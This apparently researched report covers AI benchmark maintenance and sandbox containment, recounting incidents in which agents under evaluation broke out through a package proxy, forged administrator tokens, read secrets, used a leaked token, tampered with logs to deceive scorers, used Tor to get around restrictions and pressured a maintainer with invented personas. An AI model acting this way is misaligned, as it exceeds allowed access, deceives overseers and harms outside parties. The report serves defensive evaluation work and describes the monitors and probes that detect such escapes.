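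Careful review before release doesn't prevent a benchmark from breaking later. People and models had extensively reviewed the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 needed repair. Twelve, or 13% of the benchmark, had broken because packages, websites or other outside resources had changed. Eight had environment problems such as too little memory, and 16 had tests that didn't match the instructions. Some had more than one fault.

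### What pinning can and cannot prevent

Suppose an environment has 60 unpinned dependencies, and each has a 0.5% chance per month of a release that breaks the installation. If these events are independent, the chance that the environment still installs unchanged after a year is:

(1 − 0.005)^(60 × 12) = 0.995^720 ≈ 0.027, or about 3%

It would be 74% after one month, 41% after three and 16% after six.

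The 0.5% monthly risk per package is only an illustration, and it is high compared with the failures that Malka and colleagues measured. Their builds failed at a rate of roughly 1.5% a month. For an environment with 60 packages, that implies a monthly risk per package of about a twentieth of 0.5%, and about 83% of such environments would still build after a year. But a build can succeed and still install a version that makes a benchmark's tests fail, so the true risk to an evaluation is higher than the measured build failure rate.

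Pinning every package, including indirect dependencies, removes the risk from new releases. It doesn't help if someone deletes a file or the registry becomes unavailable. The next table assumes a 0.02% monthly chance that each pinned file disappears and a 1% yearly chance of losing the registry or any one mirror.

| Arrangement | What can still break it | Chance of installing after a year |
|---|---|---|
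| Unpinned, from a public registry | Mainly new releases | 3% |
| Pinned, from a public registry | Deleted files or loss of the registry | 86% |
| Pinned, from one snapshot mirror | Loss of the mirror | 99% |
| Pinned, from two independent mirrors | Loss of both mirrors | 99.99% |

Developers often pin only some of their dependencies. Malka and colleagues tested whether Dockerfiles that followed common advice, including pinning, kept building for longer. Some rules helped, but together they explained only about 5% of the variation in whether a build still worked. One likely reason is that developers pin the packages they name but leave the base image and indirect dependencies free to change.

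### Frozen versions and security fixes

Freezing an environment preserves every vulnerability in it. Malka and colleagues reviewed 60 publications and found that some recommend exact digests, while others prefer moving image tags, which let security updates arrive automatically.

The conflict between freezing software and patching it is milder in an evaluation than on a company's servers, because evaluators already expect hostile code in the sandbox. An agent with a shell gains little from a flaw in an old copy of pandas, but a flaw in the harness, the package server or the virtual machine software could let it escape. Evaluators should therefore freeze the software inside the sandbox and quickly patch everything that contains it. Patching the outer layers doesn't change the agent's packages, but it can change timing, and patching the host's kernel also changes the kernel a container uses.

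In a cyber evaluation, the software under attack needs to be handled separately from the other software in the environment. Updating it may remove the vulnerability that the agent is supposed to exploit. Leaving the other software outdated may give the agent an easier route to the flag, so the score would measure a different skill.

A release delay holds back fixes as well as malware. If an evaluator refreshes a mirror every 30 days, a fix waits between 0 and 30 days, or 15 on average. A ten-day release delay raises this to between 10 and 40 days, or 25 on average. The longer wait is usually acceptable for packages inside the sandbox, but not for an urgent fix to the harness. A person could approve such a fix early after checking it against an advisory from someone other than the package's publisher. Without that check, an attacker who had stolen the publisher's account could get past the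 delay by describing malware as a security update.

### How package limits change scores

Many benchmark builders now cut off the network when the tests run. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) puts every dependency in the image. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) allows network access while an agent prepares the image, but none when the tests run. Both approaches prevent changes in a public registry from altering a verdict, but a correct solution can fail if it needs a package missing from the image.

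Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested offline grading in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, using SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Some of its Go tasks download packages during grading, and the benchmark had an option to grade them offline. The option rejected none of the 59 previously accepted solutions whose grading it affected. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could still be almost 5%.

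In an earlier feasibility test, Ding and colleagues chose 11 tasks whose reference solution changes the version of a Go package. Without a network, the reference solution failed on 8 of them. It passed on all 11 when they added a cache of the packages it needs, but 6 of 15 other accepted solutions failed with the same cache. In one task, three models had each added a version of a small library that was missing from the cache. Because the tasks were specially selected, the results don't measure how common the problem is, but they show that a valid solution can fail with a mirror that works for the designer's solution.

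All six solutions passed once the grader had the packages each one declared. An evaluator could therefore have a trusted machine fetch those packages after the agent has finished, then grade without network access. The trusted machine should exclude later releases of the project under test, because they may contain the answer. Ding and colleagues cite a DeepSeek report of agents already using package proxies to retrieve code from GitHub.

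A closed mirror does less harm while the agent is still working, when it can see that an installation failed and try another tool, than at grading time, when it can no longer respond.

### How rebuilt images change scores

Ding and colleagues also repeated 1,929 evaluations from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself. They ran each three times and took the majority verdict. Replacing the old images with rebuilt ones changed 16 verdicts (0.83%), only slightly more than the 10 (0.52%) that changed when the old images ran on a second computer.

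Eight of the 16 changes coincided with a different version of pytest, although Ding and colleagues did not establish that the different version caused them. The best version of the agent stayed the same, but it had led by 13 tasks out of about 200. A change of 0.83% on a 200-task benchmark affects one or two tasks, which could be enough to swap two models with nearly equal scores.

The repairs to Terminal-Bench had larger effects. When Buchanan and colleagues retested 19 agents, scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and ranks by up to three places. Most of this had little to do with packages. Five tasks whose tests had wrongly rejected valid solutions accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. A decayed environment can raise a model's score as well as lower it. On the eight tasks whose only fault was an outside change, the average pass rate fell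 by 4.6 points after the repair. The largest drop, from 53.3% to 36.7%, was on a task whose broken environment had left its tests without the correct answer, so they had accepted wrong ones.

An earlier repair by the AI company Z.ai shows more directly how missing software can lower a model's score. Z.ai reports that changing only the environments raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One change installed a package of system tools whose absence had crashed the agent, and those crashes had counted against the model.

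### Reporting a changed environment

Buchanan and colleagues recommend giving each benchmark release a number, identifying its tasks by digest and publishing a record of changes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also recommends releasing all grades. For evaluations that install packages, each score should come with:

- the digest of the sandbox image and the number of the benchmark release;
- the date of the package snapshot and a hash of its file list;
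- the installer's version, release delay and other package rules;
- the number of failed installations and the packages involved.

The evaluator should keep some details of the package server private, because agents may read published descriptions of their test, as OpenAI's agents did with the ExploitGym paper.

Publishing a list of changes to benchmark images doesn't by itself make old and new scores comparable. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (Abadji, Abdin, Adams et al., 2026) describes how the AI company Poolside repaired benchmark images, partly because tests had run into rate limits at outside package registries. Poolside published a list of the changes, but it compared its models' scores on the repaired images mainly with scores that other companies had published, which probably came from different images.

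An evaluator can check whether scores from two releases are comparable by running several models on both. Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 tasks with the old image and 126 with the new one, with nine tasks changing from failure to success and three from success to failure. Before attributing these 12 changes to the new image, the evaluator should rerun the model on the old one. If 10 verdicts change between the two runs on the old image, most of the 12 changes may be due to chance. If the same nine tasks keep passing only with the new image, the scores are not comparable, and the evaluator should report them separately.

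Maintenance can also change what a task tests. *CI-Repair-Bench* (2026) describes periodic checks in which maintainers move a broken task to the nearest configuration that works and update its logs and reference solution. Keeping the old image would let others check whether the repair made the task easier. They can run the old image with current firewalls and virtual machines, so keeping it doesn't require keeping the old containment.

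### When a missing package becomes a safety problem

Some tests leave software out on purpose. In *DuMateBench* (2026), agents have to notice missing tools, then install permitted packages or find another method. The grader runs outside the container, so a missing package can't break it, and a failure is some evidence about the agent. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), by contrast, some runs failed because the environment lacked Stata, a commercial statistics program, so those failures are little evidence of the agent's ability.

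An accidental gap can also give an agent a reason to attack the package server. The first known attempt on OpenAI's proxy, on 8 May 2026, came from an agent whose task was blocked. OpenAI says its controls balanced security and utility based on how it understood the threat at the time. But greater access might not have prevented the misuse. On 13 May, an agent needed the same missing protein file as the agent of 12 May, and it had internet access through the web cache. It searched public sources without success, then used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for the file.

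Both tasks lacked data, so adding packages to the mirror would not have helped. The evaluator has to check that the whole task works under the final network rules. Running the reference solution under those rules before each evaluation is a good start, because every outside change that Buchanan and colleagues found in Terminal-Bench had broken the reference solution. This check won't reveal missing packages that only other solutions need. Some benchmarks also lack reference solutions. For example, Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every ExploitGym task, because writing one can be extremely difficult.

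Evaluators could therefore let agents report a missing package or file and end the run. A person would check each report before deciding whether to exclude the task, so that agents couldn't use false reports to avoid hard problems. This wouldn't stop an agent determined to get a score, but it would give other agents an alternative to searching for a way out of the sandbox.

### Comparing the designs

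For most evaluations, the best compromise is an image that contains the expected packages, plus a dated snapshot mirror for the rest. If unforeseen packages are essential, a separate fetcher can add them between runs. The table applies to evaluators who store old images and snapshots and keep the outer barriers patched.

| Design | Security | Repeatability | Freedom to install | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
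| No network, all packages in the image | Highest: no package server to attack | High | Lowest: only what the image contains | Rebuild the image for each new need |
| Snapshot mirror | High: the mirror has no route to the internet | High within one snapshot | Medium: anything on the mirror | Refresh and store snapshots, patch the server |
| Mirror filled by a separate fetcher | High, if agents can't control the fetcher | High within one snapshot, with changes between them | Medium to high: new packages in later runs | Highest: review additions and maintain two systems |
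| Throwaway proxy for each run | Medium: a flaw can let an agent out, but runs share no server | Low without a lockfile or date limit | High: most public packages | Start and patch many small servers, watch their traffic |
| Shared proxy with an allowlist | Lowest: one flaw can let out many agents | Low without a lockfile or date limit | High: most public packages | One server, but it needs urgent patches and constant monitoring |

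## How can an operator tell whether the boundary holds?

An operator can probe the boundary from inside the sandbox before each evaluation and monitor the package server while the agents run. Probing finds open routes and known mistakes, but it can't rule out unknown faults, so monitoring has to catch what probing misses. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in their evaluations had attacked outside systems. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of an alert. OpenAI had let a run continue after an alert in June, and Anthropic found its cases only by searching old transcripts.

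### Testing from inside the sandbox

A useful test runs inside a sandbox with the same image, credentials and network rules as a real run. It has to cover direct connections and the services the sandbox is allowed to contact, because OpenAI's agents got out through Artifactory while direct connections were blocked.

| What to try from the sandbox | Result if the boundary holds | A case where it did not |
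|---|---|---|
| Connect directly to an outside address | No connection | Anthropic's runs at Irregular, left online by mistake |
| Look up an outside host name | No answer | The OpenAI agent that used DNS to reach a chatbot |
| Get the package server to contact a host that is not a registry | Refusal | OpenAI's agents, from 26 May |
| Write a file or create a folder on the package server | Refusal | The message boards at OpenAI |
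| Contact internal login, storage and metrics services | Refusal, unless the task needs them | OpenAI's own test of its new boundary, reported in October |

Anthropic also asks its evaluation partners to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. This finds more than a fixed checklist because the model uses the same skills a real attack would. A short test may miss what a long run would find, since OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

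### Does the network match the prompt?

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the prompt's claim of no internet access was false. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every access path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A harness could automate part of this check by trying an outside connection and aborting startup if the result contradicts the prompt.

Anthropic now wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of making claims about the network, such as "You do not have internet access." If someone leaves a route open, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

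The names in a task also need checking. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm normally checks its fictional company names against real ones, but missed a little-known domain. People constantly register new domains, so a name that was free when the designers chose it may be taken by the time of the run. Irregular therefore recommends reviewing evaluations again before each run.

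### What a passed test leaves unknown

Evaluators should repeat the tests after every change to the image, the package server, the firewall or the prompt. OpenAI notes that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. It is adding automated probers that regularly check whether its controls work.

A passed test shows only that the tested routes were closed at that moment. Three outside requests failed on OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server on 6 July, so it would have passed a test made up of those requests. About 35 hours later, agents used a zero-day to get out through the server.

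Ordinary trial runs are also a poor way to find rare behaviour. Irregular reports that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing at least one case in 100 trial runs would be:

1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.01, or 1%

If a model tries to escape in one of every 10,000 runs, an operator would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an attempt. Telling the model to escape takes far fewer runs because each one then includes an attempt, but a failed attempt still doesn't prove that no route exists. Operators can partly get around this problem by assuming that the package server will fail, giving a test agent administrator rights on it, and checking whether the outer firewall still stops the agent.

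### Normal package traffic, and how misuse hides in it

Installing pandas together with numpy, python-dateutil and six takes at least four requests to the index and four downloads. The requests are short and arrive in bursts, and the responses are often large. Many runs download the same popular packages. The agent only needs read access, and the proxy only needs to contact a few registry hosts.

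Legitimate agents also request packages that don't exist, retry failed installations and pick libraries that no other run has used, so an unusual package name is weak evidence of misuse.

An agent that misuses the proxy can stay within this pattern. When a proxy forwards a request to a forbidden host, the sandbox's traffic still goes to the proxy's usual address. Only the records of the proxy's outgoing connections show the real destination. The number of requests may not stand out either. The 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's main board average about 58 for each of the 1,200 agents, roughly the number of requests made by seven installations of pandas.

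In a cyber evaluation, the agent is supposed to attack a target, and Irregular found that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag these legitimate attacks. It also found that real incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run. Suppose that one run in 10,000 goes wrong, and a monitor catches 99% of bad runs but also flags 1% of good ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. If it flagged only one good run in 100,000, about 91% of its alerts would be real. Operators should therefore look first for events that a legitimate run should never cause.

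### Signals worth an alert

The operator can check every destination the proxy contacts against the list of registries. At OpenAI, an alert for any other host could have exposed the second escape on 8 July, eleven days before the company noticed it. The outer firewall should record these connections, since an agent that controls the proxy could alter the proxy's logs.

If agents need only read access to a package proxy, any attempt to write to it deserves attention. Agents first wrote a file to OpenAI's Artifactory proxy on 20 April, 36 days before they reached the internet through it. An alert for writes has to ignore the copies that a proxy stores as part of normal caching. At OpenAI, it would also have raised false alarms if other workloads were uploading files with the same shared credential.

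**Identity requests.** A package server has little reason to list users, request new permissions or read stored secrets. Unusual requests to identity services by Artifactory's roles triggered OpenAI's alert of 19 July. Such signals can be precise but may come late, as in this case, where agents had forged an administrator token six days earlier.

A decoy credential is a fake login that no task needs, so any use of it is suspicious. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" of this general kind. In a cyber evaluation, the agent may have to collect credentials from its target, so decoys belong on the package server and the host machine rather than on the target. An agent may recognise a decoy or never find it, so an unused decoy is not evidence of safety.

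OpenAI's new controls also check for unusual amounts of traffic and for data leaving the environment. On 12 July, an agent used Artifactory to download a 731 MB private file from Hugging Face. Some machine-learning packages are about that large, so the operator would have needed to know the file's source as well as its size to recognize the download as suspicious.

Damage can still happen before someone reads an alert. Anthropic has built a classifier that checks an agent's actions as they happen. If the agent aggressively probes the sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

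### Protecting the monitors

An agent that can change the logs can hide what it did. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to deceive the scorer, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors receive. On 19 July, agents also read credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

METR argues that operators should treat monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses internally to monitor for misaligned behaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. Operators can send logs to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change old ones. They can also make a harmless but forbidden request at regular intervals and check that the alert reaches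 a person.

### How AISI noticed its incident

AISI's case was not an escape, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

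In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used its accounts. Internet access let them cooperate without sharing a package server.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

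The alert depended partly on luck, because the agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and ordinary web traffic would have looked much more like what AISI had allowed. AISI acknowledges that it caught the activity through general monitoring, and that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls and could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

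### Three routes to discovery

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the operator intend internet access? | No | No | Yes |
| Earliest known case | Internet access through Artifactory on 26 May | January 2026 | 25 July |
| What led to discovery | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | A review of old transcripts, begun on 23 July | An alert on 28 July |
| How quickly the operator stopped the runs | Not at all after the first alert; began after 5 hours 34 minutes on 19 July | Stopped all cyber evaluations on the day the review began | Within an hour of the alert |

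OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, but staff let the run continue. A more sensitive monitor would not have changed that decision. OpenAI now says some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Anthropic's transcripts had contained evidence of the incidents for months, but the company's automated review had covered only a sample of them, after the runs had ended. When it searched the transcripts after OpenAI's announcement, it identified the first three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. The first search missed the January case, so evaluators should keep old transcripts and search them again when they learn of a new kind of incident.

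Irregular investigated and found that the same faulty evaluation had affected several of its customers. An operator who shares a finding quickly may therefore help other companies discover their own cases.

### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. These rules apply to alerts from its monitors of models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI says these monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

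The change in the default matters more than the exact number of minutes, because a real alert like the one on 27 June should now lead to a pause.

A similar limit for ordinary security alerts would also have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, so staff would have had to pause the runs by about 13:03, before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

An hour can still be too long, because the agents reportedly compromised Artifactory within about half an hour of starting a test. OpenAI is developing a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and tools to halt all evaluations of a given workload, agent or task type. The tools to halt whole groups would help when hundreds of runs share a message board, since stopping only the run that triggered an alert would leave the others running.

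### Official guidance on containment and reporting

In August, Mehta (2026), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued in *Out of Bounds* that the OpenAI incident exposed deep flaws in AI regulation as well as in the companies' security. Public bodies in several countries have since published advice.

The most detailed US document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the national standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA). It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including monitoring for unexpected activity, testing and securing the monitors, preserving evidence, and notifying affected parties and the government. The guidance is voluntary, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

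The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be implicit, so the definition can cover AISI's case even though the agents did not escape and AISI had not specifically told them to avoid such use of the internet.

Another of the ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Before OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, testing the rebuilt server on the assumption that it would fail could have shown that it still had a route to the internet.

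Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, followed on 12 November. It recommends working out in advance how agents could misuse their tools and network access, giving agents short-lived credentials, and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute wants to help develop standards but does not seek to impose requirements on developers. In the US, NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing, and an update to NIST's general guidelines for responding to security incidents as future work.
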